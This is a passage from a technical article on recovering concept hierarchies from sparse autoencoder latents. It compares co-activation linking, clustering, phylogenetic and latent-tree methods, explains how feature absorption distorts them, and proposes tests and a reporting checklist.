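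Minimizing description length instead of the number of active latents can help when concepts are independent. If "blue" and "square" each appear in 25% of inputs, adding a latent for "blue square" lowers the average number of active latents from 0.50 to 0.44. But it raises the description length from 1.62 to 1.73 bits, so minimizing description length keeps the two general concepts.

For nested concepts, the result depends on the code. The table compares the bird example with the earlier case in which five kinds of animal, each present in 5% of inputs, make up all the animals. It leaves out activation strength, which is constant in both.

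| Latents and code | Birds and other animals | Five kinds of animal |
|---|---|---|
| No general "animal" latent, each latent coded separately | 1.008 bits | 1.432 bits |
| "Animal" and its children, each latent coded separately | 1.098 bits | 2.243 bits |
| "Animal" first, then each child separately if it applies | 0.992 bits | 1.714 bits |
| With or without "animal", using a code that allows for every dependence | 0.992 bits | 1.392 bits |

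With an ordinary flat code, description length penalizes the parent, as sparsity does. In the bird example, adding the parent shortens the description if the code sends the children only when the parent applies. This is the comparison in which Ayonrinde and colleagues' hierarchical code won. With five kinds, though, the dictionary with no parent has the shorter description, because the hierarchical code doesn't use the fact that an animal can be only one kind at a time. If the code allows for every dependence, both dictionaries have the same description length because they contain the same information, so any difference in length comes from restrictions on the code.

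Encoding the parent takes more bits when its activation strength varies. In the GPT-2 example, the approximate formula assigns about 21.6 bits to every active latent. It ranks dictionaries of the same size exactly as L0 does, so switching from L0 to this formula would not help a researcher choose one with less absorption.

### An explicit model can also be wrong

These designs resemble likelihood methods in phylogenetics, although this comparison is new and their creators don't make it. Likelihood can correct long-branch attraction, but it joined the long branches, as parsimony did, when its model ignored differences between sites. Designs with built-in links likewise replace a general preference for few active latents with specific claims about which latents are parents and children. Those claims can remove absorption if they are true, but they can also create false links if the concepts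 aren't related that way.

Likelihood is consistent under the right conditions, and Cao and colleagues' result for a single pair is much weaker than consistency. Grandien and colleagues note that researchers have not agreed on what criteria a meaningful hierarchy of features should satisfy, which makes independent comparisons of these designs difficult.

A wrong assumption may still increase the reconstruction error. If a concept sometimes appears without its supposed parent, a Tree SAE has to turn off the child's latent on those inputs, while an SAE without the gate would not. A higher error for the Tree SAE on those inputs would therefore count against the link. Agreement between designs is also more informative when their assumptions differ. The H-SAE and the Tree SAE both force a child to depend on its parent, so they could make the same mistake. A link that also appears in a feature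 forest, which does not force this dependence, has better support.

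## Drawing the hierarchy from extracted features

A standard SAE returns a flat list of latents, so the researcher has to work out which are parents and which are children. The most common method is to check which latents are active together. Others compare the latents' directions or fit a tree to a table of attributes. These methods can give different hierarchies for the same model, partly because absorption affects them differently.

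### Linking latents that are active together

The usual method draws a link from one latent to another if the first is nearly always active when the second is. Wittenmayer, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *CFM*, used it to arrange concepts from an image model, and Grandien and colleagues adapted it to draw the CLIP hierarchy with the "pool" grouping. For a possible parent $p$ and child $c$, both teams calculate

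$$C_{pc} = \frac{\sum_{x:\ p \text{ and } c \text{ active}} a_c(x)}{\sum_{x:\ c \text{ active}} a_c(x)}$$

where $a_c(x)$ is the activation of the child's latent on input $x$. If these activations were all equally strong, $C_{pc}$ would be the share of the child's inputs on which the parent is also active. The weighting gives more influence to inputs that activate the child strongly.

Grandien and colleagues' procedure has five steps:

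1. Run the SAE on 500,000 images, keep the 64 strongest latents for each image, and discard any latent that is active on fewer than 20 images.
2. Calculate $C_{pc}$ for every pair of latents and draw a link from $p$ to $c$ if it is at least 0.9.
3. Remove small, isolated groups, in which the top latent has fewer than five descendants.
4. Remove any latent whose children make up at least 5% of the dictionary, or about 307 of its 6,144 latents.
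5. Remove links that a longer path already implies. If "animal" leads to "bird" and "bird" leads to "swift", the direct link from "animal" to "swift" is redundant.

The threshold of 0.9 is a compromise, since a much higher one leaves a far smaller graph. The procedure also needs a way to handle near-duplicates, because two latents active on almost the same inputs would each qualify as the other's parent.

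The result depends on what counts as one input. Fields and cows often appear in the same photograph, so comparing whole images could link them. Wittenmayer and colleagues therefore compare small patches of each image. Using patches does not separate kinds from parts, however, and they accept both "leatherback turtle" and "turtle shell" as children of "turtle".

Testing links one at a time can also give a child a set of parents that rarely occur together. If three parents are each active on 90% of a child's inputs, all three may be active on only 70% of them. Shen and colleagues test the whole set of parents together. Their latent for appellants was active on 442 of the 448 tokens that activated all three of its parents, but on at most 38% of the tokens that activated any single parent. With the same dictionary, 66% of multi-parent relations held up on new data when parents were chosen as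 a set, compared with 35% when links were chosen separately.

### How absorption removes a link

In the bird example, "animal" is active on 25% of inputs and "bird" on 5%. If each has its own latent, $C_{pc}$ is 1 and the procedure links them. After full absorption, the "animal" latent is active only on the 20% of inputs that contain other animals. $C_{pc}$ is then 0, so lowering the threshold cannot restore the link.

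The resulting graph may have no visible gap. Suppose a "living thing" latent is active on every animal and is not absorbed. If "animal" is not absorbed either, the graph runs from "living thing" to "animal" to "bird", and step 5 removes the direct link from "living thing" to "bird". If "animal" is absorbed, no path to "bird" runs through "animal", so the direct link stays. "Animal" and "bird" then look like siblings, although the "animal" latent now means "an animal of none of the other kinds".

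If the two latents were independent, about 5,000 of the 500,000 inputs would activate both. After absorption none do, which can't be a coincidence. But true siblings that exclude each other, such as "bird" and "fish", would also never be active together.

A link can survive partial absorption because $C_{pc}$ ignores how strongly the parent is active. But the weighting can lower $C_{pc}$. Suppose the "bird" latent has an activation of 1 on half of all birds and 2 on the other half, and "animal" is inactive on the half where "bird" has an activation of 2. The two latents are active together on 50% of birds, but $C_{pc}$ is only 0.33.

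Absorption should therefore make a recovered hierarchy shallower than the model's own. Grandien and colleagues found that only about 80 of the 2,120 linked latents in a TopK SAE were at the third level or deeper, compared with about 1,147 of 3,341 in a type of Matryoshka SAE that nests sparsity levels instead of dictionary sizes. Both SAEs were trained on the same CLIP data, so the difference in depth comes from the extractors, but the comparison doesn't show that absorption caused it.

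The matching pursuit SAE gave no links for CLIP. Grandien and colleagues think the SAE's step-by-step selection keeps similar latents from being active together. Since other SAEs yielded thousands of links from the same data, the empty graph is not evidence that CLIP lacks a hierarchy.

### Latents that gain false children

A latent that is active on 95% of inputs will be active on about 95% of the inputs that activate any unrelated latent. With a threshold of 0.9, it becomes the parent of almost every other latent. A latent that is active somewhat less often can still gain rare children by chance. If it is active on 85% of inputs, an unrelated latent that is active on 1,000 inputs has almost no chance of becoming its child. For an unrelated latent that is active on only 20 inputs, the minimum that Grandien and colleagues allow, the chance is about 40%.

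Step 4 removes latents with too many children, which may include real parents. Because it runs before step 5, it counts grandchildren that have a direct link as children. An "animal" latent with labradors, beagles and several hundred other kinds beneath it would be deleted.

Another remedy is to divide the conditional frequency by the parent's overall frequency. For the latent that is active on 95% of inputs, this gives about 1, which means no association. For "animal" and "bird" it gives 1/0.25, or 4. But this test would not rule out the meaningless latent that Cao and colleagues found, which was active on 20% of tokens. Its ratio with most of its false children is about 5, higher than the true parent's. Coincidence cannot explain so much overlap. The latent's direction closely matches the main direction of variation in the model's activity, so it may respond to a general property of that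 activity rather than to a concept.

Less active latents can also have false children. In one of Grandien and colleagues' graphs, a latent for birds in flight against an open sky had children for moons and plants. They attribute these links to spurious co-occurrence.

### Clustering by direction

Hierarchical clustering can build a tree from the latents' decoder directions alone. It starts with each latent in its own group, merges the two most similar groups, and repeats until one group remains. The result is a tree diagram called a dendrogram. Absorption has the opposite effect on this method:

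| | "Animal" active when "bird" is | Cosine between their directions |
|---|---|---|
| Separate latents | 100% | 0 |
| With absorption | 0% | 0.71 |

With separate latents, the link between parent and child shows up in co-activation but not in the latents' directions. Absorption reverses this, so a researcher could examine pairs of latents that have similar directions but are never active together. This would miss many cases like "short", whose direction barely overlaps with its parent's.

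A dendrogram also cannot show that one latent is the parent of another, because every latent is a tip and, as Grandien and colleagues point out, the inner points only mark where groups merge. Suppose "bird" and "fish" have both absorbed "animal". Each then has a cosine of 0.71 with "animal" and 0.5 with the other. Clustering first merges "animal" with whichever happens to be slightly closer, perhaps "bird", and then adds "fish". The resulting dendrogram seems to show that birds are more closely related to animals than fish are.

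### Trees from attribute profiles

Biologists' methods start from a table of tips and characters. To make one for a model, a researcher could choose some concepts as tips and test whether the model represents each as having certain attributes, such as fur or flight. A probe is safer for this than an SAE latent, because absorption might cause a "has wings" latent not to activate on swifts even though a probe could still detect the attribute.

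The researcher could then look for the tree with the fewest changes. They could instead turn the differences between profiles into distances and use neighbor joining, a fast method that repeatedly pairs the tips it estimates to be neighbors in the tree.

Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri (2024), in *PhyloLM*, used neighbor joining to build trees with whole language models as the tips. They treated short prompts as genes and the models' continuations as variants of those genes. They calculated the distance between two models from how often both continued a prompt in the same way. Their trees covered 111 open-source and 45 closed models and largely matched the known relationships. For five models in the Mistral family, the tree had the same shape as their documented history.

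The trees in *PhyloLM* have a real ancestry to recover because developers often create a language model by training an existing one further. Concepts inside a single model have no such ancestry, so *PhyloLM*'s success is little evidence that the same method would work for them.

### The bat and the swift

The following argument, which applies Felsenstein's calculation to a table like this, is new. Suppose that the model groups the concepts "bat" and "shrew" as mammals and "swift" and "ostrich" as birds. For each attribute, the model has one default value for mammals and one for birds. Each animal inherits its category's default unless it is an exception.

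An exception is the counterpart of a change along a branch. Let *P* be the probability that the bat is an exception for a given attribute, and likewise the swift. Let *Q* be the same probability for the shrew and the ostrich, and also the probability that the two categories have different defaults. If *P* is 0.3 and *Q* is 0.05, Felsenstein's formulas give these results:

| Grouping that the attributes support | Share of attributes | Expected in 1,000 |
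|---|---|---|
| Bat with shrew, swift with ostrich (true) | 4.1% | 41 |
| Bat with swift, shrew with ostrich | 7.9% | 79 |
| Bat with ostrich, shrew with swift | 2.3% | 23 |
| None | 85.7% | 857 |

Parsimony converges on the wrong tree because *P*² (0.09) is greater than *Q*(1 − *Q*) (0.0475). The true grouping has more support than the bat–swift grouping in about 10% of samples with 100 attributes, and almost never with 1,000.

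About 97% of the support for pairing the bat with the swift comes from attributes on which both are exceptions and nothing else has changed. If an attribute has only two values and mammals and birds share the same default, any two exceptions must have the same value.

Clustering the profiles by overall similarity leads to the same mistake. The shrew and the ostrich match on 86% of attributes, more than any other pair, because they have so few exceptions. The bat and the shrew match on only 68%. Clustering therefore joins the shrew to the ostrich first and never recovers the mammals as a group.

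The numbers are invented, and a real ostrich is not a typical bird. The example shows that the error is possible if a model's attributes follow this pattern, but not that any model's attributes actually follow it.

### What the calculation assumes

The calculation requires attributes to pass down a single tree. Training does not pass attributes down a tree, although the trained model might look as if it did. The geometry that Park and colleagues found resembles inheritance, but it does not show how often a child concept departs from its parent's defaults. A concept may also inherit from two parents, as "bat" may from "mammal" and "flying animal".

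The calculation makes another doubtful assumption, that all attributes share the same *P* and *Q*. Among mammals, laying eggs is a rare exception and being active at night is a common one. Parsimony can still fail when the probabilities vary, as long as the same concepts have the most exceptions across attributes.

Independence is the least plausible assumption. "Flies", "has wings" and "catches insects in flight" tend to occur together in text, so a model is likely to encode them together. SAE latents can be even more redundant. In the deeper CLIP hierarchy, Grandien and colleagues found about 1,700 latents that overlapped heavily with a sibling, meaning that more than half of the inputs that activated either latent activated both.

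Correlated attributes make a result look more certain than it is. Suppose a table of 1,000 attributes contains only 100 independent ones, each appearing in ten versions. The expected counts are still 41 and 79, but the actual counts vary from table to table as much, in proportion, as they would with 100 attributes. The bat–swift grouping would beat the true one in about 83% of such tables. A bootstrap that treated all 1,000 columns as independent would typically give the bat–swift grouping nearly 100% support.

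Correlation can also cause an error that would not otherwise occur. If *P* is 0.2 instead of 0.3, parsimony is consistent. Of 1,000 attributes, about 43 support the true grouping and 37 support pairing the bat with the swift. Adding seven more attributes that describe flight would make parsimony choose the wrong pairing.

These doubts do not make parsimony safe to use. Felsenstein anticipated the reply that his models do not fit real data, and called it "a confession of ignorance rather than validation". Someone who builds a concept tree by counting changes still needs a reason to think coincidences do not favor one wrong grouping.

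### Latent tree models

Latent tree models extend phylogenetic methods to other kinds of data by placing the observed variables on a tree whose other points are hidden variables. Zwiernik (2017) explains in *Latent tree models* that for two-state variables, the correlation between two points is the product of the correlations along the path between them. In the symmetric model used here, a branch with a probability of change *p* has a correlation of 1 − 2*p*, which is 0.4 for the branches to the bat and the swift and 0.9 for the others.

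For four tips, the method multiplies the correlations within the two pairs of each possible grouping and chooses the largest product:

$$\text{bat–shrew, swift–ostrich:}\quad 0.36 \times 0.36 = 0.130$$

$$\text{bat–swift, shrew–ostrich:}\quad 0.144 \times 0.729 = 0.105$$

$$\text{bat–ostrich, shrew–swift:}\quad 0.324 \times 0.324 = 0.105$$

The rule finds the true grouping from the same attributes that mislead parsimony. It is equivalent to using Steel's corrected distances, because taking logarithms turns the products into sums. But it needs a lot of data. By a rough calculation, it would be right about 86% of the time with 1,000 independent attributes and almost always with 10,000.

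Choi, Tan and colleagues (2010), in *Learning Latent Tree Graphical Models*, developed two algorithms that also allow observed variables inside the tree. This suits concept hierarchies, because "mammal" can be a parent instead of another tip. Their test uses the distance $d = -\log|\rho|$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between two variables. "Mammal" is the parent of "bat" if "bat" is farther than "mammal" from every other concept by exactly the distance between "mammal" and "bat". In this example, the swift is 1.02 from "mammal" and 1.94 from "bat", while the shrew is 0.11 from "mammal" and 1.02 from "bat". Both differences are about 0.92, which is also the distance between "mammal" and "bat".

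Choi and colleagues prove that their algorithms converge on the true tree under three conditions:

- The data come from a latent tree.
- Every hidden variable has at least three neighbors.
- Neighboring variables are neither independent nor perfectly dependent.

*Nonparametric Latent Tree Graphical Models* (2014) proves a similar result for neighbor joining without assuming a particular family of distributions. Zwiernik adds that, for symmetric two-state variables, the amount of data needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of tips if every branch has a correlation above about 0.71. The bat's branch, at 0.4, is well below that, so a large hierarchy with this many exceptions could need much more data.

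The guarantees also depend on what the researcher treats as a variable. Using the latents themselves, observed across many inputs, can violate the guarantees' assumptions. A tree in which "animal" is the parent of "bird" and "fish" requires the two children to be independent once an animal is present. If "animal" is active on 25% of inputs and each child on 5%, both children should be active together on 1% of inputs. If the children exclude each other, they are never active together, and the guarantee no longer applies. Using concepts as tips and attributes as data avoids this particular problem.

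Latent tree models also need a simplicity criterion. Choi and colleagues exclude hidden variables that don't change the predictions, and limit how many states a hidden variable can have. Without such a limit, one hidden variable with 16 states could reproduce any data about four two-state concepts. Zwiernik notes that when data such as medical surveys do not come from a tree, methods that balance fit against the number of parameters tend to do better than those that search for the "true" tree.

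Correlated attributes can mislead latent tree models too. Suppose some attributes are only different descriptions of flight, true of the bat and the swift and false of the other two animals. Once these make up more than about 1.5% of the table, the bat–swift grouping has the largest product.

A researcher can detect this problem by comparing the two smaller products, which should be equal, as they are above, if the data come from a single tree. When 2% of the attributes describe flight, the three products are 0.118, 0.111 and 0.089. With 10,000 otherwise independent attributes, the gap between the smaller two would be about six standard deviations, which would be a reason to consider a graph in which the bat has two parents. Equal products would not prove that the data came from one tree, since the mixtures that Matsen and Steel studied would pass the same test.

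## Testing a recovered hierarchy

A recovered hierarchy may describe the model, or only the method that produced it. Repeating the analysis can reveal random error, and scores computed from the latents can reveal links that don't behave like inclusion. But a researcher usually needs a case with a known answer, or an experiment on the model itself, to detect a biased criterion.

### Repeating the analysis

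Grandien and colleagues trained each of their SAEs three times. The graph from the TopK SAE on CLIP contained 2,120 latents on average, with a standard deviation of 42, and they concluded that the learned structure is not sensitive to training. But graphs of similar size can contain different links. Nelson and colleagues found that TopK runs on DINOv2 shared only about half of their active latents. A stricter check would match latents between runs and count the links that recur.

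Links that recur across training runs can still be wrong. The H-SAE produced the most stable graph in the study. It had 6,137 latents and 5,776 links in every run because its design fixes both numbers. In Plascencia's experiments, the final losses of 20 training runs agreed to three decimal places, but none recovered the planted features.

Testing on held-out data can give false confidence in a wrong tree, just as the bootstrap can. Suppose a researcher splits the 1,000 attributes in the bat example into halves, draws a tree from one half and checks it against the other. In each half, about 40 attributes support pairing the bat with the swift and about 20 support the true grouping, so the second half would support the same wrong tree as the first.

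### Scores that need no answer key

When nobody knows the true hierarchy, a researcher can still check whether the latents behave as a hierarchy implies. Grandien and colleagues list seven requirements. The most basic is that each latent should stand for something coherent. They measure this with an existing monosemanticity score, the average similarity between images, weighted by how strongly each one activates the latent:

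$$s_m = \frac{\sum_{i,j} \tilde a_i\,\tilde a_j \cos(e_i, e_j)}{\sum_{i,j} \tilde a_i\,\tilde a_j}$$

Here $e_i$ is the embedding of image $i$, the list of numbers that the image model computes for it, and $\tilde a_i$ is the latent's activation on that image, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. Photographs of swifts have more similar embeddings than photographs of animals in general, so a "swift" latent should score higher than an "animal" latent. The score can therefore also stand in for how specific a concept is. The other six requirements concern parents and children:

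| Requirement | How Grandien and colleagues score it |
|---|---|
| Abstractness | Share of links in which the child has a higher monosemanticity score than the parent |
| Sibling similarity | Average cosine between the typical embeddings of a parent's children |
| Activation implication | How often the parent is active when the child is |
| Activation dominance | How often the parent's activation is at least as strong as the child's, when both are active |
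| Frequent refinement | How often at least one child is active when the parent is |
| Conditional correlation | Rank correlation between the parent's activation and its strongest child's, on inputs with an active child |

The abstractness score was tested on ImageNet, a collection of photographs whose classes have a known hierarchy. The child was more specific than the parent in 94% of the links, so a real hierarchy does well on this score.

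A false hierarchy can also score well. For example, a latent might respond to both zebras and toasters, as strongly as the separate latent for whichever is present. As the parent of "zebra" and "toaster", it would score perfectly on implication, dominance, refinement and correlation. It would normally pass on abstractness too, since a mixture of zebras and toasters is more varied than either. Only sibling similarity would count against it. A "flying animal" latent above "bat" and "swift" could pass even that test, and so could "mammal" above "bat" and "shrew". Both parents of "bat" can score well, so the scores can't establish which one the model uses for a given task.

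Sibling similarity also needs a baseline. The average similarity between any two TopK latents is 0.61 on CLIP and 0.03 on DINOv2, so a sibling similarity of 0.6 is about average on CLIP but far above average on DINOv2. Near-duplicate latents also raise the score because they are almost identical to each other.

Some scores mostly measure whether the method did what it was designed to do. A graph that keeps only links with at least 90% co-activation will score well on implication, and the H-SAE guarantees implication by construction. When Grandien and colleagues used a different similarity measure to link the latents of a matching pursuit SAE, the graph scored 0.94 on dominance and 0.80 on sibling similarity, but 0.12 on implication and 0.03 on abstractness. The low abstractness score means that nearly all the supposed children were less specific than their parents.

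### Six extractors on three models

Grandien and colleagues compared six kinds of SAE on CLIP, DINOv2 and Gemma-4 E2B, a Google model that accepts images as well as text. All the images came from CC3M, a collection of captioned pictures from the web. For CLIP and DINOv2, they calculated the scores on 500,000 images they had not used to draw the graphs. The table shows the average graph for CLIP.

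| SAE | Latents in the graph | Links | Latents at the third level or deeper |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 2,120 | 3,011 | 80 |
| Li and Ren's grouped penalties | 974 | 2,641 | 3 |
| Matryoshka with nested dictionary sizes | 1,012 | 1,683 | 2 |
| Matryoshka with nested sparsity levels | 3,341 | 6,170 | 1,147 |
| H-SAE | 6,137 | 5,776 | 0 |
| Matching pursuit | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Most of the hierarchies had little below the second level. The TopK SAE, which has no hierarchical design, did well on abstractness and sibling similarity, but its parents and children were inconsistent in strength, and its parents were often active without any of their children. Grouped penalties brought no clear improvement. The Matryoshka SAE with nested dictionary sizes had abstractness scores close to chance, although this type had greatly reduced absorption on first letters.

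Nested sparsity levels gave the deepest graph and generally better co-activation scores, but specificity rose clearly only between the first and second levels. The average overlap between a latent and its closest sibling also rose from 0.07 at the first level to 0.49 at the second, so some of the extra depth may consist of near-duplicates.

The H-SAE scored near zero on abstractness, where chance would give 0.5. One parent latent responded to kitchens and living rooms, but its child latents had no clear connection to either. Grandien and colleagues attribute this more to incoherent child latents than to the hierarchical structure itself. Muchane and colleagues trained their H-SAE on text, so the result for images may not apply to language models.

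The ranking of the SAEs was similar for all three image models, though the graphs for DINOv2 were smaller, with 833 latents for TopK. On Gemma-4, matching pursuit produced a single parent with its children in two of three runs. Grandien and colleagues infer that the difficulties come from how researchers train SAEs, not from the models. If they are right, the depth of a recovered hierarchy is weak evidence about the depth of the model's own hierarchy.

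They acknowledge that the scores use embedding similarity in place of human judgment, so they recommend looking at the hierarchies as well. They also acknowledge that every graph except the H-SAE's depends on a procedure that considers only conditional co-activation, which may not suit every SAE.

### Soft absorption

The first-letter absorption rate does not count partial absorption. Grandien and colleagues found a form of partial absorption they call soft absorption, in which the parent's activation falls as the child's rises. The average conditional correlation between parent and child activations was positive for every SAE with a graph, but each SAE had a substantial number of parents with a negative correlation.

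Absorption can produce this pattern. Suppose "animal" always has strength 1 in the model, "bird" varies in strength, and the "bird" latent has absorbed half a unit of "animal" for each unit of "bird". As "bird" gets stronger, the "bird" latent also supplies more of "animal", so the "animal" latent has less to add.

| Strength of "bird" in the model | "Bird" latent | "Animal" latent |
|---|---|---|
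| 0.5 | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| 1.0 | 1.12 | 0.50 |
| 1.5 | 1.68 | 0.25 |
| 2.0 | 2.24 | 0.00 |

The first three rows all satisfy the inclusion rule, but an alarm that required an "animal" activation of at least 0.6 would catch only the example with the weakest "bird" activation. A "weapon" alarm with the same problem would be least reliable on the clearest examples of rifles.

The scores that detect soft absorption can also give false positives. For "short", whose specific part was about eight times as long as its S part, even a perfect SAE would activate the child far more strongly than the parent and score zero on dominance. The strengths of a parent and child might also be unrelated in the model itself, so a clearly negative correlation is better evidence of soft absorption than one near zero.

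### Planting the answer

In synthetic data, the researcher chooses the true hierarchy. The toy experiments in earlier sections mostly introduced one kind of difficulty at a time. A method meant for real models should be tested on all the difficulties below, which those sections suggest are the most likely sources of error.

| What to plant | Correct result | Error it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Two concepts from different categories, each with far more exceptions than the rest | Each stays in its own category | Long-branch attraction |
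| A child that never appears without its parent | A link, with the parent's latent active whenever the child is present | Absorption |
| Ten attributes that all describe flight | The same grouping as with one | Double counting |
| Concepts that occur independently, as often as those in the real data | No links | Links that the method produces regardless |

The planted hierarchy has to be recoverable, so the parent's strength should vary independently of the child's. Otherwise, as in the bird example, the data could equally have come from two concepts that exclude each other.

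The comparison also has to separate the effect of nesting from the effect of rarity, since nesting made features rarer in the earlier experiment. Plascencia proposes a control with matched frequencies, for example features that are just as rare but have no parent.

The scoring code needs its own test. Before looking for merged features, Plascencia ran the detector on artificial cases, including the dictionary that theory predicts for two nested features. Without this check, a count of zero might mean only that the detector didn't work. A count of zero also doesn't rule out rare merges. At 95% confidence, the true rate could still be as high as 14% after 20 runs without a merge, or 1.5% after 200.

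A researcher can also shuffle each latent's activations independently across the inputs, which removes any hierarchy. Each latent is still active equally often, but any remaining overlap is due to chance. If the method still draws links, its thresholds are too loose or some latents are active almost everywhere. The shuffle doesn't catch false links based on associations that are real but not hierarchical. "Bird" and "nest" occur together more often than chance predicts, so a false link between them would disappear from the shuffled data, as a true one would.

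It is often most informative to plant the rival hierarchy in simulated data, as Huelsenbeck did for Strepsiptera. In the bat example, the researcher would estimate how often each animal is an exception, simulate tables of 1,000 attributes from the mammal–bird tree and run the same method on them. Parsimony would pair the bat with the swift almost every time, so finding that pairing in the original data would be no reason to reject the mammal–bird tree.

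### Viruses with a recorded family tree

Synthetic data follow rules the researcher wrote, but a real model may follow different ones. Biologists have the same problem with simulated sequences. In an experiment described in a Macmillan biology textbook, Hillis and colleagues avoided this problem in 1992 by growing a family tree in the laboratory. They split one culture of bacteriophage T7, a virus that infects bacteria, into two lineages and used one as the outgroup. They split the other again after every 400 generations until it had produced eight lineages. They also added a chemical that causes mutations, to make the amount of change and homoplasy typical of real studies.

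They then gave data from the end points to other researchers without revealing the history. Those researchers reconstructed the order of branching exactly and inferred more than 98% of the ancestors' states correctly. The textbook adds that the experiment did not cover all conditions. The regular splits produced a symmetrical tree, which is a favorable case.

Sousa, Zé-Zé and colleagues (2008), in *Exploring tree-building methods and distinct molecular data*, grew a less symmetrical tree from the same virus, with 14 end points and branches of very different lengths. They sequenced 4,824 bases from each end point. From the combined sequences, parsimony and ordinary likelihood each got two of the 11 internal branches wrong. One of the errors had 52% to 86% bootstrap support, depending on the method. When the researchers reduced the tree to eight end points in a nearly symmetrical arrangement,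 many methods still got a short internal branch wrong. They therefore attributed the errors more to short branches than to asymmetry.

They also simulated 100 data sets on the true tree, using rates of change estimated from the viruses. One of the two errors appeared in the simulations, but the other never did. A test with a planted hierarchy can therefore miss an error that the same method makes on real data.

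A method can also find the true tree by luck. UPGMA, a clustering method that assumes every lineage changes at the same rate, recovered the true tree from the real sequences, although a statistical test rejected that assumption. In the simulations it found the true tree only 4% of the time, compared with 30% for parsimony and 54% for likelihood. A researcher who tested the methods only on the real sequences would have preferred UPGMA.

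Neural networks have no close equivalent of the virus experiment. Researchers could train a small network on text about invented animals, using a taxonomy they chose, but they would only know the hierarchy in the data. The network might arrange the animals differently, and finding out would still require experiments on it.

### Probes and interventions

A silent parent latent is ambiguous. The model may not represent the parent on that input, or the SAE may have moved it into another latent. The experiments on "short" by Chanin and colleagues provide a way to tell these apart:

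1. Train a linear probe for the parent on labeled inputs and check its accuracy on others.
2. Find inputs on which the probe detects the parent but the parent's latent is inactive.
3. On those inputs, switch off the child's latent and measure the effect on an answer that depends on the parent.
4. Repeat the edit, but leave in place the part of the child's latent that lies along the probe's direction.

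If the first edit damages the answer and the second does not, the parent's direction was still contributing to the answer while its latent was inactive. This happened with "short". In these edits, Chanin and colleagues also added back the activity the SAE had failed to reconstruct, so that its ordinary errors would not affect the answer.

The probes matter because an SAE latent is a poor substitute for labels. None of the Gemma Scope latents detected first letters as well as the probes did. Latents from very sparse SAEs gave few false alarms but missed many words, while those from denser SAEs missed fewer words but gave more false alarms. A researcher who looked only at the inputs that activate a latent most strongly would never see the misses.

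This test can also go wrong. A probe for "animal" might have learned to detect grass if most of the labeled animals were outdoors. Labeled examples that break this association help, as does a control edit of the same size along an unrelated direction. If the edit has no effect, the model may still use the information elsewhere, as when Gemma-2-2B had already copied the first letter to another position. Researchers can only test parents for which labels exist.

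The test for the bat should include both candidate parents. Removing the "mammal" direction should affect answers about milk and fur, and removing the "flying animal" direction should affect answers about wings. If each removal affects its own set of answers but not the other, the model uses both parents.

### New data

Latents can be nested in one body of text and not in another. Dorrell found nested pairs among the commonly active latents of the GPT-2 SAE on computer code and on French and German Wikipedia, but none on English Wikipedia or on web text like the SAE's training data.

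These cases did not reveal a hidden hierarchy. On English web text, the parent in the French case responds to foreign words, such as "résumé". French text consists almost entirely of foreign words, so the parent is active on most of it, including whenever a latent for words like "as" and "like" is active. On web text, the parent was inactive on 2,115 of the 2,129 occasions when one such grammatical latent was active. A hierarchy drawn from the French text alone would have wrongly placed that grammatical latent under the one for foreign words.

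Dorrell also kept the text the same and applied the SAE, which he had taken from layer 8, to other layers of GPT-2.

| Layer | Variance left unexplained | Nested pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 77% | 146 |
| 6 | 47% | 22 |
| 7 | 30% | 0 |
| 8 | 14% | 0 |
| 9 | 25% | 0 |
| 10 | 138% | 3 |

At layer 6, one latent was the parent in 18 of the 22 pairs. It was active on all of the first 40 tokens in a passage, whereas the figure at layer 8 was between 6% and 38%. Its children also responded only near the start of a passage, so it was active wherever they were. Every nested pair in the table appeared in both halves of the tokens, so a check on resampled data would have accepted them all.

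New data thus expose links that depend on one source of text and latents that no longer mean what their labels suggest. New data are less useful for showing that a hierarchy is absent. Because a single exception can satisfy Dorrell's condition, latents that are nested almost all the time can go undetected. A link that holds on every source may still reflect a pattern the sources share, such as birds appearing with nests.

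### When criteria disagree

Disagreement between methods with different biases can suggest what went wrong. For example, if two features have similar directions but do not activate together, that suggests absorption, which a researcher can test by probing for the parent concept. If parsimony pairs the bat with the swift and a latent tree model pairs it with the shrew, the researcher should check how many exceptions each animal has and whether several attributes describe the same thing.

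Different criteria for choosing the extractor also lead to different settings. Chanin and colleagues found the clearest first-letter latents at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of Gemma-2-2B and 50 to 100 in the second half, whereas the measure based on overlapping decoder directions had given about 200. They caution against treating their range as optimal, because the best value varied from letter to letter. Someone who needs a hierarchy could build it at the L0 values from both criteria and treat links that appear under only one as unconfirmed.

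Disagreement between methods doesn't show which one is right, and a majority vote would favor the most common bias. Most of the extractors discussed here limit the number of active latents, so several of them may omit the same parent. Interventions take the most work and are most worthwhile on disputed links.

### A procedure and a reporting list

The following order puts the cheap tests first and leaves the expensive ones for links that matter:

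1. Choose the target, and the inputs it covers, before extracting any features.
2. Run the whole method on planted cases, including one with no hierarchy. If it fails on a difficulty that the real data are likely to contain, change the method.
3. Run it on the model with several random seeds and on shuffled activations. Drop links that do not recur, and tighten the thresholds if the shuffled data produce links.
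4. Score the remaining links on new inputs, ignoring any score that the method guarantees.
5. Draw the hierarchy again with a criterion that has a different bias, and list the links that change.
6. Simulate data from the most plausible rival hierarchy and see whether the method would have returned the same answer.
7. Use probes and interventions on the disputed links and on those that someone will rely on.

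A published hierarchy is hard to judge without the following information:

- the target, the model and layer, and the data used to draw and test the hierarchy
- the type of extractor, its dictionary size and L0, and the number of training runs
- the rule for drawing links, its thresholds, and whether it allows several parents or none
- how many latents the researcher removed or left without links, and why
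- the results on planted and shuffled data, including the failures
- which scores the method guarantees, and the chance level for the others
- which links changed with the seed, the data or the criterion
- how many links the researcher tested by intervention, how they chose them and how many failed
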